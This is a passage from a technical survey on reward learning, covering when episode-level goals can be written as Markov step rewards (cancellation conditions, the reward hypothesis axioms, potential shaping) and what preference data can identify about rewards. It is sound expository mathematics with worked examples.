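*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) points out that uniqueness of this kind doesn't guarantee that estimates converge to the right utility function. For example, dividing u by 2, then 3, and so on never changes the preferences it represents, but in the limit every option has utility zero, which represents total indifference. Fixing the unit and zero point in advance prevents this. The paper also proves that, for choices among sums of money that depend on the state of the world, data sufficient to recover a subjective expected utility maximizer's preferences are also sufficient to recover their beliefs and utility function.

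That result assumes that money is worth the same in every state. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values money at u whether or not it rains. Another gives rain a probability of 1/2 but values money at (4/3)u when it rains and (2/3)u when it doesn't. For both, probability times value is (2/3)u if it rains and (1/3)u if it doesn't. They will therefore make the same choices among bets on the weather, and those choices can't show whether a person thinks rain is more likely or values money more when it rains.

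## Which goals for whole episodes can be written as rewards on single steps?

Reinforcement learning usually treats the value of an episode as the sum of the rewards for its steps. Consumer theory makes the same assumption, called additive separability, about goods instead of steps, and data can contradict it in either case.

### A score for getting both steps right

Suppose a software agent repairs a program in two steps. It opens either the faulty file (a) or a correct one (b), then applies patch c or patch d. The repair passes only if the agent opens the faulty file and applies patch c, so the episode's score G is 1 for (a,c) and 0 for the other three combinations.

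If the score were a reward f for the first action plus a reward g for the second, we would have

G(a,c) + G(b,d) = f(a) + f(b) + g(c) + g(d) = G(a,d) + G(b,c)

The actual scores add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so no step rewards can produce them. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies g by a constant.

Even the ranking of the four episodes has no additive form. Since (a,d) ties with (b,d), f(a) must equal f(b), and since (b,c) ties with (b,d), g(c) must equal g(d). All four episodes would then tie, but (a,c) is better than the rest.

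Step rewards can't put the correct repair first and keep the other three tied, as the score does. If a and c each earn 1 and the other actions earn nothing, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The correct repair still comes first, but two incorrect repairs now get partial credit. Suppose one policy always gets exactly one step right, while another gets both right 40 percent of the time and neither otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.4 to 0, but the first has the higher average total of step rewards, 1 to 0.8.

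For some other scores, step rewards can reproduce the ranking of episodes but not the scores themselves. If the four episodes score 9, 3, 3 and 1, the equation fails because 9 + 1 is not 3 + 3, but step rewards that total 2, 1, 1 and 0 rank the episodes correctly. Matching the ranking is enough if the agent controls what happens, but not if chance is involved, because the sizes of the scores then matter too.

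All this assumes that the state at the second step doesn't record which file the agent opened. If it does, the second reward can be 1 for patch c after the faulty file and 0 otherwise, which removes the conflict. But the test can then no longer rule out any set of four scores, because we can always set the first reward to 0 and the second to the whole score. This is the redescription problem again. It usually applies in full to language models, because their state is the entire text so far, so any score for a finished text can be written as a sum of rewards for single tokens.

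### The cancellation conditions

For longer episodes, we need a general version of the equation above. Suppose we have a list of comparisons, in each of which one episode is at least as good as another. The list is balanced if, at every step, the better episodes contain the same actions as the worse ones, counting repeats. If rewards are additive, the two sides of a balanced list have the same total reward, so no episode in it can be strictly better than the one it is compared with. This requirement is called a cancellation condition, and its order is the number of comparisons in the list.

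The repair agent violates a condition of order two. The episode (a,c) is strictly better than (b,c), and (b,d) ties with (a,d). Together, (a,c) and (b,d) contain a, b, c and d once each, and so do (b,c) and (a,d).

A ranking of finitely many combinations has an additive representation exactly when it satisfies the cancellation conditions of every order. This result comes from probability theory, where the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. De Finetti asked whether a few simple conditions guarantee that a ranking of events by likelihood fits some assignment of probabilities. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample and supplied the missing condition. Dana Scott reproved their result in 1964 with a method that, as *Scaled Boolean Algebras* notes, also works for quantities other than probability.

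A five-step example shows why low orders are not enough. Suppose an examiner ranks episodes by which steps were right, starting from 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14 marks for steps 1 to 5. Only four pairs of episodes with no right step in common have equal totals, and the examiner breaks those ties as follows:

| Better: right steps | Worse: right steps | Marks for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 17 |
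| 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 19 |
| 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 24 |

If the examiner also ignores any right steps that two episodes share, the resulting ranking is complete and transitive. But the list is balanced, because steps 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each of the first two columns and steps 2 and 5 appear once in each. Since every comparison is also strict, no marks for single steps, including the original ones, can produce the ranking. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) builds examples in a similar way, by breaking ties in a ranking that has an additive form.

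We can use linear programming, as with Afriat's inequalities, instead of checking the conditions one by one. The unknowns are the step rewards, and each comparison is a linear inequality between sums of them. Since we can again choose the scale of the rewards, we can require a gap of at least 1 for each strict comparison.

If the inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The weights can be whole numbers, and repeating each comparison as many times as its weight gives a balanced list that contains a strict comparison. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) therefore describes the cancellation conditions as ruling out any such certificate of infeasibility. Scott's proof is the geometric version of this argument. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains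 that the proof separates the strict comparisons from the ties with a hyperplane, whose coefficients supply the values.

In Afriat's theorem, a forbidden cycle plays the same role. Contradictions there take the form of cycles because each inequality links only two shopping trips. A comparison of episodes involves an unknown for every step, so a contradiction can be a more complicated list, like the examiner's.

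### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, the question is what a designer can ask for using Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They consider three kinds of task:

| Task | What the designer specifies | When a reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | A set of good policies | Every good policy is optimal and every other policy is worse |
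| Policy ordering | A ranking of policies, possibly partial | Expected returns from the start rank them the same way |
| Trajectory ordering | A ranking of episodes of a fixed length, possibly partial | Returns rank them the same way |

For each kind, some tasks in some environments provably have no Markov reward. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the good policies take a different action in each state. An agent that must use each of two tools once, in either order, has this kind of task. Together, the two good episodes contain the same actions as the two bad ones, so the good episodes can't both have higher total rewards than both bad ones. The failure here doesn't depend on ties. A more familiar example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

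In some finite environments, rewards can express every possible set of acceptable policies. With one state and two actions, for example, a reward can make either action best or make them tie, which covers every case. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem by restating it as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set.

A single policy is much easier to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the policy is deterministic and needs no memory, we can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider it too weak to require only that the reward make the desired policy optimal. Training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies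 correctly.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. For each policy, it computes the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that action and state, so each requirement is again a linear inequality.

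For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares the good policies only with their neighbours, the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. This is enough because we can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal. If we start from a bad policy, the last bad policy we reach before entering the good set is a neighbour. This neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every good one, so the starting policy is also worse than every good one.

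The running time is polynomial in the length of the task's description, but that description can be very long. With 3 actions, there are 81 deterministic policies for 4 states and about 3.5 billion for 20 states. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If each state's reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists for a given policy ordering is NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments and found that, under nearly every setting they tried, some could not be expressed as rewards on single steps. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The agent should choose action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, action 1 means staying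 put and action 2 means changing rooms, so following the instruction keeps the agent in the first room. In the second environment the effects are swapped, so it keeps the agent in the second room. A reward that depends only on the room can't favour the first room over the second and also the second over the first.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received along the way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for this to hold. They represent a goal as a preference relation over gambles whose prizes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

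- **Completeness and transitivity:** any two gambles can be compared and the comparisons are transitive, as for preferences over ordinary options.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold exactly when preferences over gambles follow the expected value of some utility function u on whole histories. Each step's reward can then be the change in u at that step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it can require remembering the full history.

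A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Write t·A for a step t followed by the gamble A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or erase it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the other exchanges A and B.

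Their theorem says that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility function has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h, where r is a Markov reward and the empty history has utility 0. One direction is short. If A is the history h and B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h), so we can set r(t) = u(t). The other direction follows by subtracting the formula for one continuation from the formula for another.

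The repair agent's score satisfies all five axioms. It can be written as a reward of 1 for patch c and 0 for every other action, with γ = 1 after the faulty file and γ = 0 after the sound one. Opening the sound file then makes later rewards count for nothing, as if the episode had ended. The earlier contradiction depended on using the same discount after either file. A discount that varies with the step is a limited form of memory, because the product of the discounts so far determines how much the next reward counts.

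The task of using each tool once still can't be written as rewards on single steps. The agent should prefer tool 2 after using tool 1, and tool 1 after using tool 2, but γ can't be negative, so the first step can't reverse the ranking of options for the second.

### Risk, constraints and competing aims

Given the theorem, the debate over the reward hypothesis becomes a debate over whether the axioms hold, and several ordinary-looking goals break one of them. The completeness axiom excludes goals whose parts can't be ranked against each other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions justice and mercy as values that people may be unable to rank, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that anyone who encodes a purpose as a reward accepts this restriction, often without noticing.

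Risk aversion can conflict with the temporal axiom. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total winnings, and it must choose between 7 for certain and a coin toss for 16 or nothing. If it has nothing so far, the certain 7 is better, since √7 ≈ 2.65 and the coin toss has an expected utility of (√16 + √0)/2 = 2. If it already has 20, the coin toss is slightly better, since (√36 + √20)/2 ≈ 5.24 and √27 ≈ 5.20. The right choice depends on past winnings, but a Markov reward can depend on them only if the state includes them.

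Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility of the original return.

Goals that penalize variance have a deeper problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose the goal is the average total minus four times its variance. The best policy is to add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1, so the total is always 1. Always adding 1 raises the average to 1.5, but the penalty for its variance of 0.25 reduces the value to 0.5.

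Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the temporal axiom and suggest enlarging the state. This makes the right policy expressible, because the agent can then be rewarded for choosing the opposite of a remembered number. But this goal also violates independence. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but if we mix each half and half with a certain 0, the first mixture has a value of 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second has a value of 0, so the ranking reverses. Expected returns always satisfy independence, so enlarging the state cannot reproduce the whole ranking.

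Constraints on averages violate independence too. Suppose a delivery robot's fast route earns 1 for speed and −1 for safety, while its slow route earns 0 for speed and 1 for safety. Its goal is to maximize average speed while keeping average safety at 0 or above. Choosing the route by coin toss meets the safety constraint, but always driving fast doesn't, so the coin toss is better. Now suppose the robot must take the slow route half the time. Tossing a coin the rest of the time gives an average speed of 0.25. Driving fast the rest of the time gives 0.5 and now meets the constraint, because average safety is exactly 0, so the ranking reverses.

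Skalse and Abate show that when there are several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes, for example, the goal of helping whoever does worse. If two people can get 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 each, the last option is best under that goal. But with any positive weights, one of the unequal outcomes has a higher weighted sum.

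An absolute priority, such as never accepting any added risk of disaster in return for a better safe outcome, violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an agent with this priority. Suppose we give disaster a utility of −1,000,000, a modest safe outcome 1 and a good one 2. The agent would still accept a chance of disaster just under one in a million to get the good outcome instead of the modest one. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. If we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, a theorem of Melvin Hausner replaces the single utility with a list of numbers, which we compare by the first entry, using later entries only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to rewards on single steps, with safety as the first entry and ordinary reward as the second.

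Time preferences can also conflict. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
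| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, and if it recalculates, it plays again. If it does this every day, it ends up with the worst plan. Pitis proves that a Markov reward on the original states cannot, in general, combine objectives with different discount factors if the combined preferences must be consistent over time, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and rank two options equally whenever they are equal under every objective.

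### What enlarging the state costs

When a goal can't be written as rewards on single steps only because the state omits something, the standard fix is to add the missing information. The square-root goal can be written exactly this way once the state includes the running total. The reward for each step is the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one, and these differences sum to the utility of the final total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this method, which it calls stock augmentation, for a range of risk-sensitive goals. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines it with more general kinds of discounting. For objectives with different discount factors, Pitis needs only one extra parameter per objective.

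Recording the entire history would work for any utility function on histories, but two actions and 20 steps give more than a million possible action sequences. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) finds optimization over all history-dependent policies intractable for this reason, and lets the policy depend only on the state, the time and the reward so far. A reward machine keeps even less information. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as a finite automaton that stores just enough about past events to make the reward Markov again. The repair agent needs only one bit to record whether it opened the right file.

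Whoever designs the reward has to know which bit to store. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one route, a Markov reward can transform the return in any way. But designing that reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward no longer encourages the same behaviour in other environments. Instructions about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start", have the same problem. In any one environment, we could list the states from which return is possible and penalize the others, but no single reward does this for every environment because the list differs between them.

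A larger state also makes the scores weaker evidence about the intended objective. Once the state records everything, step rewards can fit any scores for whole episodes, so a good fit is no evidence that the objective is additive. Comparisons between episodes can still be impossible to fit with a single reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers from a language model. In pooled judgements, the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three differences in reward would have to sum to zero, but the judgements imply a sum of 3 log 2, so no single reward can fit all three comparisons, however detailed the description of the answers.

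An episode can also be valued without summing step rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from a value for each whole episode and doesn't assume that it can be split into step rewards. *Stop Summation* (2025) keeps step scores but values a chain of reasoning by its lowest one. For two steps marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the minimum equals the repair agent's score. In the paper's experiments, language models trained on the sum instead learned to produce more of the "thinking" steps that tended to score highly, whether or not these led to a solution. In one training example, using the minimum made every step less likely and reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most.

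## What do end-of-episode scores reveal about single steps?

Suppose a judge values an episode by adding up rewards for its steps, and reports the exact total for every episode an agent could complete. These totals still don't reveal the step rewards. If an episode scores 7, the judge may have given 3 for the first step and 4 for the second, or 5 and 2. Other episodes that share the first step don't show which split is right, because adding 2 to the first step's reward and taking 2 from every way of continuing leaves their totals unchanged.

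### How credit moves between steps

Potential shaping is the general form of this change. We assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, this changes the return by

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

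The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over an episode of n steps, the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the start and at the end, shaping changes the step rewards but not the total for any episode.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping, which lets a designer add rewards during training without changing which behaviour is best. If the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, shaping lowers the expected return from state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so the policies keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour unless we know something about the environment.

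Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a converse for episode totals. If two reward functions give every full episode the same return, they differ only by potential shaping, at least for steps the agent can reach. To see why, pick a state s and a route to it from the start. Whatever the agent does after s, the two returns for the whole episode must agree, so the part after s must exactly make up for any difference that arose before it. The gap between the two returns from s onwards is therefore the same for every continuation, and we can call it Φ(s). The return from s is the reward for the next step plus γ times the return from the next state s′. Subtracting one reward function's version of this equation from the other's gives

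Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′)

which is the shaping formula rearranged.

### Fourteen step rewards and eight scores

Suppose the repair agent now chooses a file, then a function, then a patch, with two options each time, and its state records every choice so far. There are 2 possible first steps, 4 second steps and 8 third steps, which makes 14 step rewards, but only 8 finished repairs to score. We assume no discounting.

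Each score is the sum of three step rewards, so the scores give 8 equations in 14 unknown step rewards. The equations are independent because each third step appears in only one of them. That leaves 14 − 8 = 6 free numbers, which are the potentials of the six intermediate states, two after the choice of file and four after the choice of function.

If the repair passes only when all three choices are right, one episode scores 1 and the other seven score 0. The table below lists four sets of step rewards that produce exactly these scores. Any step not listed earns 0 in all four sets.

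| Step | Credit at the end | Credit at the start | Credit by chance of passing | Penalty and refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Right function, after the right file | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Wrong function, after the right file | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 5 |
| Right patch, after two right choices | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong patch, after two right choices | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

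"Credit at the start" awards the mark as soon as the agent opens the right file and removes it at the agent's first mistake. "Credit by chance of passing" sets the potential of each intermediate state to the probability that random choices would complete the repair from there. "Penalty and refund" subtracts 5 when the agent opens the right file and adds 5 back at the next step, whatever the agent does.

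We can choose any values for the six rewards for the first two decisions, then set each third-step reward to bring that episode's total to its score. The scores therefore place no limit on how much credit an early step deserves.

End-of-episode scores show what the agent can still achieve after each choice. In all four columns, an agent that opens the right file can still reach a total of 1, and an agent that opens the wrong file can't. This shows the consequences of the choice, but not whether the examiner cares about the choice of file for its own sake.

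Scores are more informative when different routes lead to the same state. The version of the repair agent with two steps and no memory of which file it opened has one intermediate state and four step rewards. The only way to change those rewards without changing any score is to add a number to both first-step rewards and subtract it from both second-step rewards. If opening file a and applying patch c scores 5, and opening file b and applying patch c scores 3, then opening a must be worth 2 more than opening b. We can't infer this in the tree, where applying patch c after a and applying it after b are different steps with separate rewards.

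### Text generation is a tree

Language models write text in an environment of this shape, because their state is the whole text so far. An agent can reach a given text from its prompt only by writing its tokens in order. Every unfinished text has its own free potential. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of exactly three tokens, a single prompt has about 2.5 billion of these potentials.

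*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the whole score to the token that ends the answer, a convention called "credit at the end". Final scores alone give no reason to prefer this convention to any other way of dividing the credit.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, after each step of a mathematical solution, the probability that the solution already contained a mistake. The only feedback was whether the final answer was right. In a preliminary version, they used the highest of these estimates as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon made meaningful predictions only after the last step and gave the same trivial value after all the earlier ones. This did not make its training results worse, because the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is right. To get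 useful estimates for the earlier steps, Jia and colleagues had to change how the estimates combine, which is one of several ways to assign credit by adding an assumption.

Other work seems to show that feedback on whole answers can be enough to locate individual errors. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers without first fitting a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calculates a reward for each token from how much this training raised or lowered the token's probability. One example takes a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changes the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere.

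However, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that token rewards related by potential shaping imply the same preferences between answers to a prompt. Their formula selects one reward function from each family related in this way, using the value of continuing an unfinished text optimally as that text's potential. This choice is sensible and may be a good way to find errors. But even an odd reward function like "penalty and refund" would fit the same comparisons equally well, so they can't show on their own that the judge objected to those particular words.

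### How different kinds of evidence compare

Skalse and colleagues study what unlimited evidence of various kinds can reveal about a reward function. They represent each kind of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that evidence can distinguish R₁ from R₂. So f divides reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the data show only which group the true one belongs to.

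We can also represent what we want from the inferred reward as a function, g. For instance, if we want an optimal policy, g(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R. The evidence is good enough for this purpose if any two reward functions with the same value of f also have the same value of g, no matter how many reward functions share each value of f.

Processing data can't restore lost information. If total exam marks don't reveal the marks for single questions, a class ranking calculated from the totals can't reveal them either.

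The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The same algebra works without discounting for the repair tree, because every episode ends after three steps. In the table below, a fragment is a stretch of an episode that can start and stop anywhere and may contain no steps. A noisy judge sometimes picks the worse option, while a noiseless judge never does. The last column gives the number of free dimensions in the repair tree's 14 step rewards, assuming the episodes don't all tie.

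| Evidence | Theorem | What stays free | Repair tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact totals of full episodes | 3.7 | Shaping with zero potential at the start | 6 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | 3.8 | Nothing | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | 3.9 | Shaping with the same potential k at every start | 7 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | 3.10 | At least the unit; at most any change that keeps the order of step rewards and leaves zeros at zero | 1 to 14 |
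| Noiseless comparisons of full episodes | 3.11 | At least the unit and shaping with the same k at every start | 8 to 14 |
| Choices between lotteries over full episodes | 3.12 | The unit and shaping with the same k at every start | 8 |

No kind of evidence about full episodes can determine the rewards for steps that the agent can't reach from the start, because those steps never occur in an episode.

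Theorem 3.7 is the result proved above. Exact totals for fragments of an episode would determine the reward of every step, because a single step is a fragment whose total is its reward.

**Noisy comparisons.** Theorems 3.8 and 3.9 assume that the probability of preferring episode or fragment y to x is

exp(βG(y)) / [exp(βG(x)) + exp(βG(y))]

where G is the return and β measures how reliable the judge is. With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and prefers the step with probability p, its reward must be (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]. For β = 1 and p = 0.73, the reward is about 1. This recovers every reward exactly, but only if we know β. Otherwise the unit stays free.

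Comparing fragments of different lengths also requires the judge to say whether a step is better than nothing, which is an odd question. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider the more usual case of fragments with equal length. Adding the same constant to every step then changes both totals by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same, although the best policy can change when episodes differ in length. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step means it gains 1 point per step instead, which gives it a reason to avoid the goal.

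If the judge compares only full episodes, the probabilities determine the difference between any two totals but not the totals themselves. In the repair tree, this adds one more free number to the six potentials. For language models, each prompt adds one such number, since judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that a reward model trained this way is "not an absolute measurement device". If an answer to one prompt gets a reward of 2 and an answer to another gets 1, that doesn't show that the judge thinks the first answer is better.

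For noiseless comparisons, Theorem 3.10 gives a range because the result depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state, the discount factor is 0.9, and two actions give rewards of 1 and 1.9. Taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which ties with taking the second once. Only rewards in the ratio 1 to 1.9 produce this tie, so the comparisons determine the rewards up to a positive scale factor. But if each episode contains just one rewarded step, the comparisons show only the order of the rewards and which are positive, zero or negative.

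For full episodes, Theorem 3.11 gives only a lower bound on what stays free, and Skalse and colleagues note that more stays free in some environments. The repair tree is one of them. Step rewards in a tree can produce any set of totals, so the ranking allows every set of totals with the same order. The number of free dimensions is 6 plus the number of different totals. If all eight totals differ, there are 14 free dimensions, so the ranking rules out some combinations of rewards but doesn't fix any number or ratio. If the only totals are pass and fail, there are 8, and a ranking that reports ties loses only the zero point and unit of the scores.

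**Lotteries.** In Theorem 3.12, the judge chooses between gambles over episodes and maximizes the expected return. As with the gambles over tea and water, these choices determine the value of every episode up to the choice of zero point and unit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the matching result that rescaling and shaping the step rewards changes episode returns only by a positive factor and an added constant.

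### Why a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more

Noisy comparisons are better evidence than perfect ones of how much better one episode is than another, because a perfect judge always picks the better episode, whether it is better by 1 or by 1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better episode 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1, 88 percent if it is 2 and 95 percent if it is 3. The rate of mistakes therefore measures the gap, much as the probability of winning tea measured the value of coffee.

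This works only if we know how the judge's mistakes depend on the gap between episodes. A judge who picks the worse episode one time in ten, whatever the gap, reveals only the ranking. Even two plausible models of the mistakes can give different relative gaps for the same choices. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73 percent of the time and C to B 98 percent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, C's lead over B is about four times A's lead over B. If the judge's errors follow a normal distribution instead, it is only about 3.4 times as large. Now suppose an agent can have A for certain, or a gamble that gives C with probability 0.27 and B otherwise. The gamble is better than A under Bradley–Terry but worse under normal errors. The theorems assume that the noise model is correct, so they don't address the problem of choosing the wrong one.

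Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the rate of mistakes measures importance at all. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large, although the medical one matters far more. The rate of mistakes here measures how easy the difference is to see. Real data sets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is not enough to estimate a rate. A reward model can still pool information from similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on which pairs it treats as similar.

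To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a Bradley–Terry model trained only on which answer people preferred. We would expect some advantage, because the test used the same kind of data that the first model was trained on. But the difference should have been small if the Bradley–Terry model already recovered the strength of people's preferences.

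### When the ambiguity is harmless

The ambiguity left by exact totals doesn't matter if we only want an optimal policy for the same environment. Shaping with zero potential at the start leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of imperfect policies too. Adding a constant to all returns or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either. So choices between lotteries are also enough, as are noisy comparisons of full episodes if the noise model is right. An agent trained on any column of the repair table should learn the same three choices.

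Noiseless rankings are enough if the agent controls what happens, but they can fail when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk, with equal chances of winning and of losing 10. The average reward for taking the risk is 0.5 if a win is worth 11, and −0.5 if a win is worth 9. In both cases a noiseless judge ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the ranking can't show whether the agent should take the risk.

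The result would be different if the judge evaluated decisions instead of outcomes. With a prize of 11, the judge would rank both risky outcomes above playing safe, because taking the risk was the right decision whether or not it paid off. With a prize of 9, the judge would rank both below playing safe. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind identify the optimal policies even without noise. But the judge must already know which decisions are optimal, and in many tasks that is what the developers hoped to learn.

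When a language model adds a token to a text, the environment adds no randomness, but training the model is still a kind of gamble because developers don't know which prompts users will send, and improving answers to some prompts can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while they trained a model on comparisons, and 27 percent ended with a higher loss than at the start. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is much better overall. They prove that no method that uses only rankings of answers can always find the best model among those available.

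Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for a model that can't tell in advance which strategy suits a question. Suppose there are three equally common questions and three strategies, with these values:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
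| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy is best overall, although it comes second on every question. If its values were 0.1 instead of 0.9, it would still come second every time, but its total would be only 0.3. Rankings can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that any method that learns from perfect rankings will, for some objective, produce a model that falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. They suggest that this may hold back training on reasoning in particular, since judges will mark down double-checking on easy questions, even if it prevents serious errors on hard ones.

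Zhao and colleagues show that noise doesn't solve this problem in a version of the Bradley–Terry model where the odds of preferring one answer equal the ratio of the two answers' values. Multiplying every value for one question by ten leaves those odds unchanged, so the comparisons can't show how much that question matters relative to the others. The exponential version in Theorem 3.9 avoids this because its odds depend on the differences between values, which are measured in the same unit for every question.

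### Reading step rewards as values

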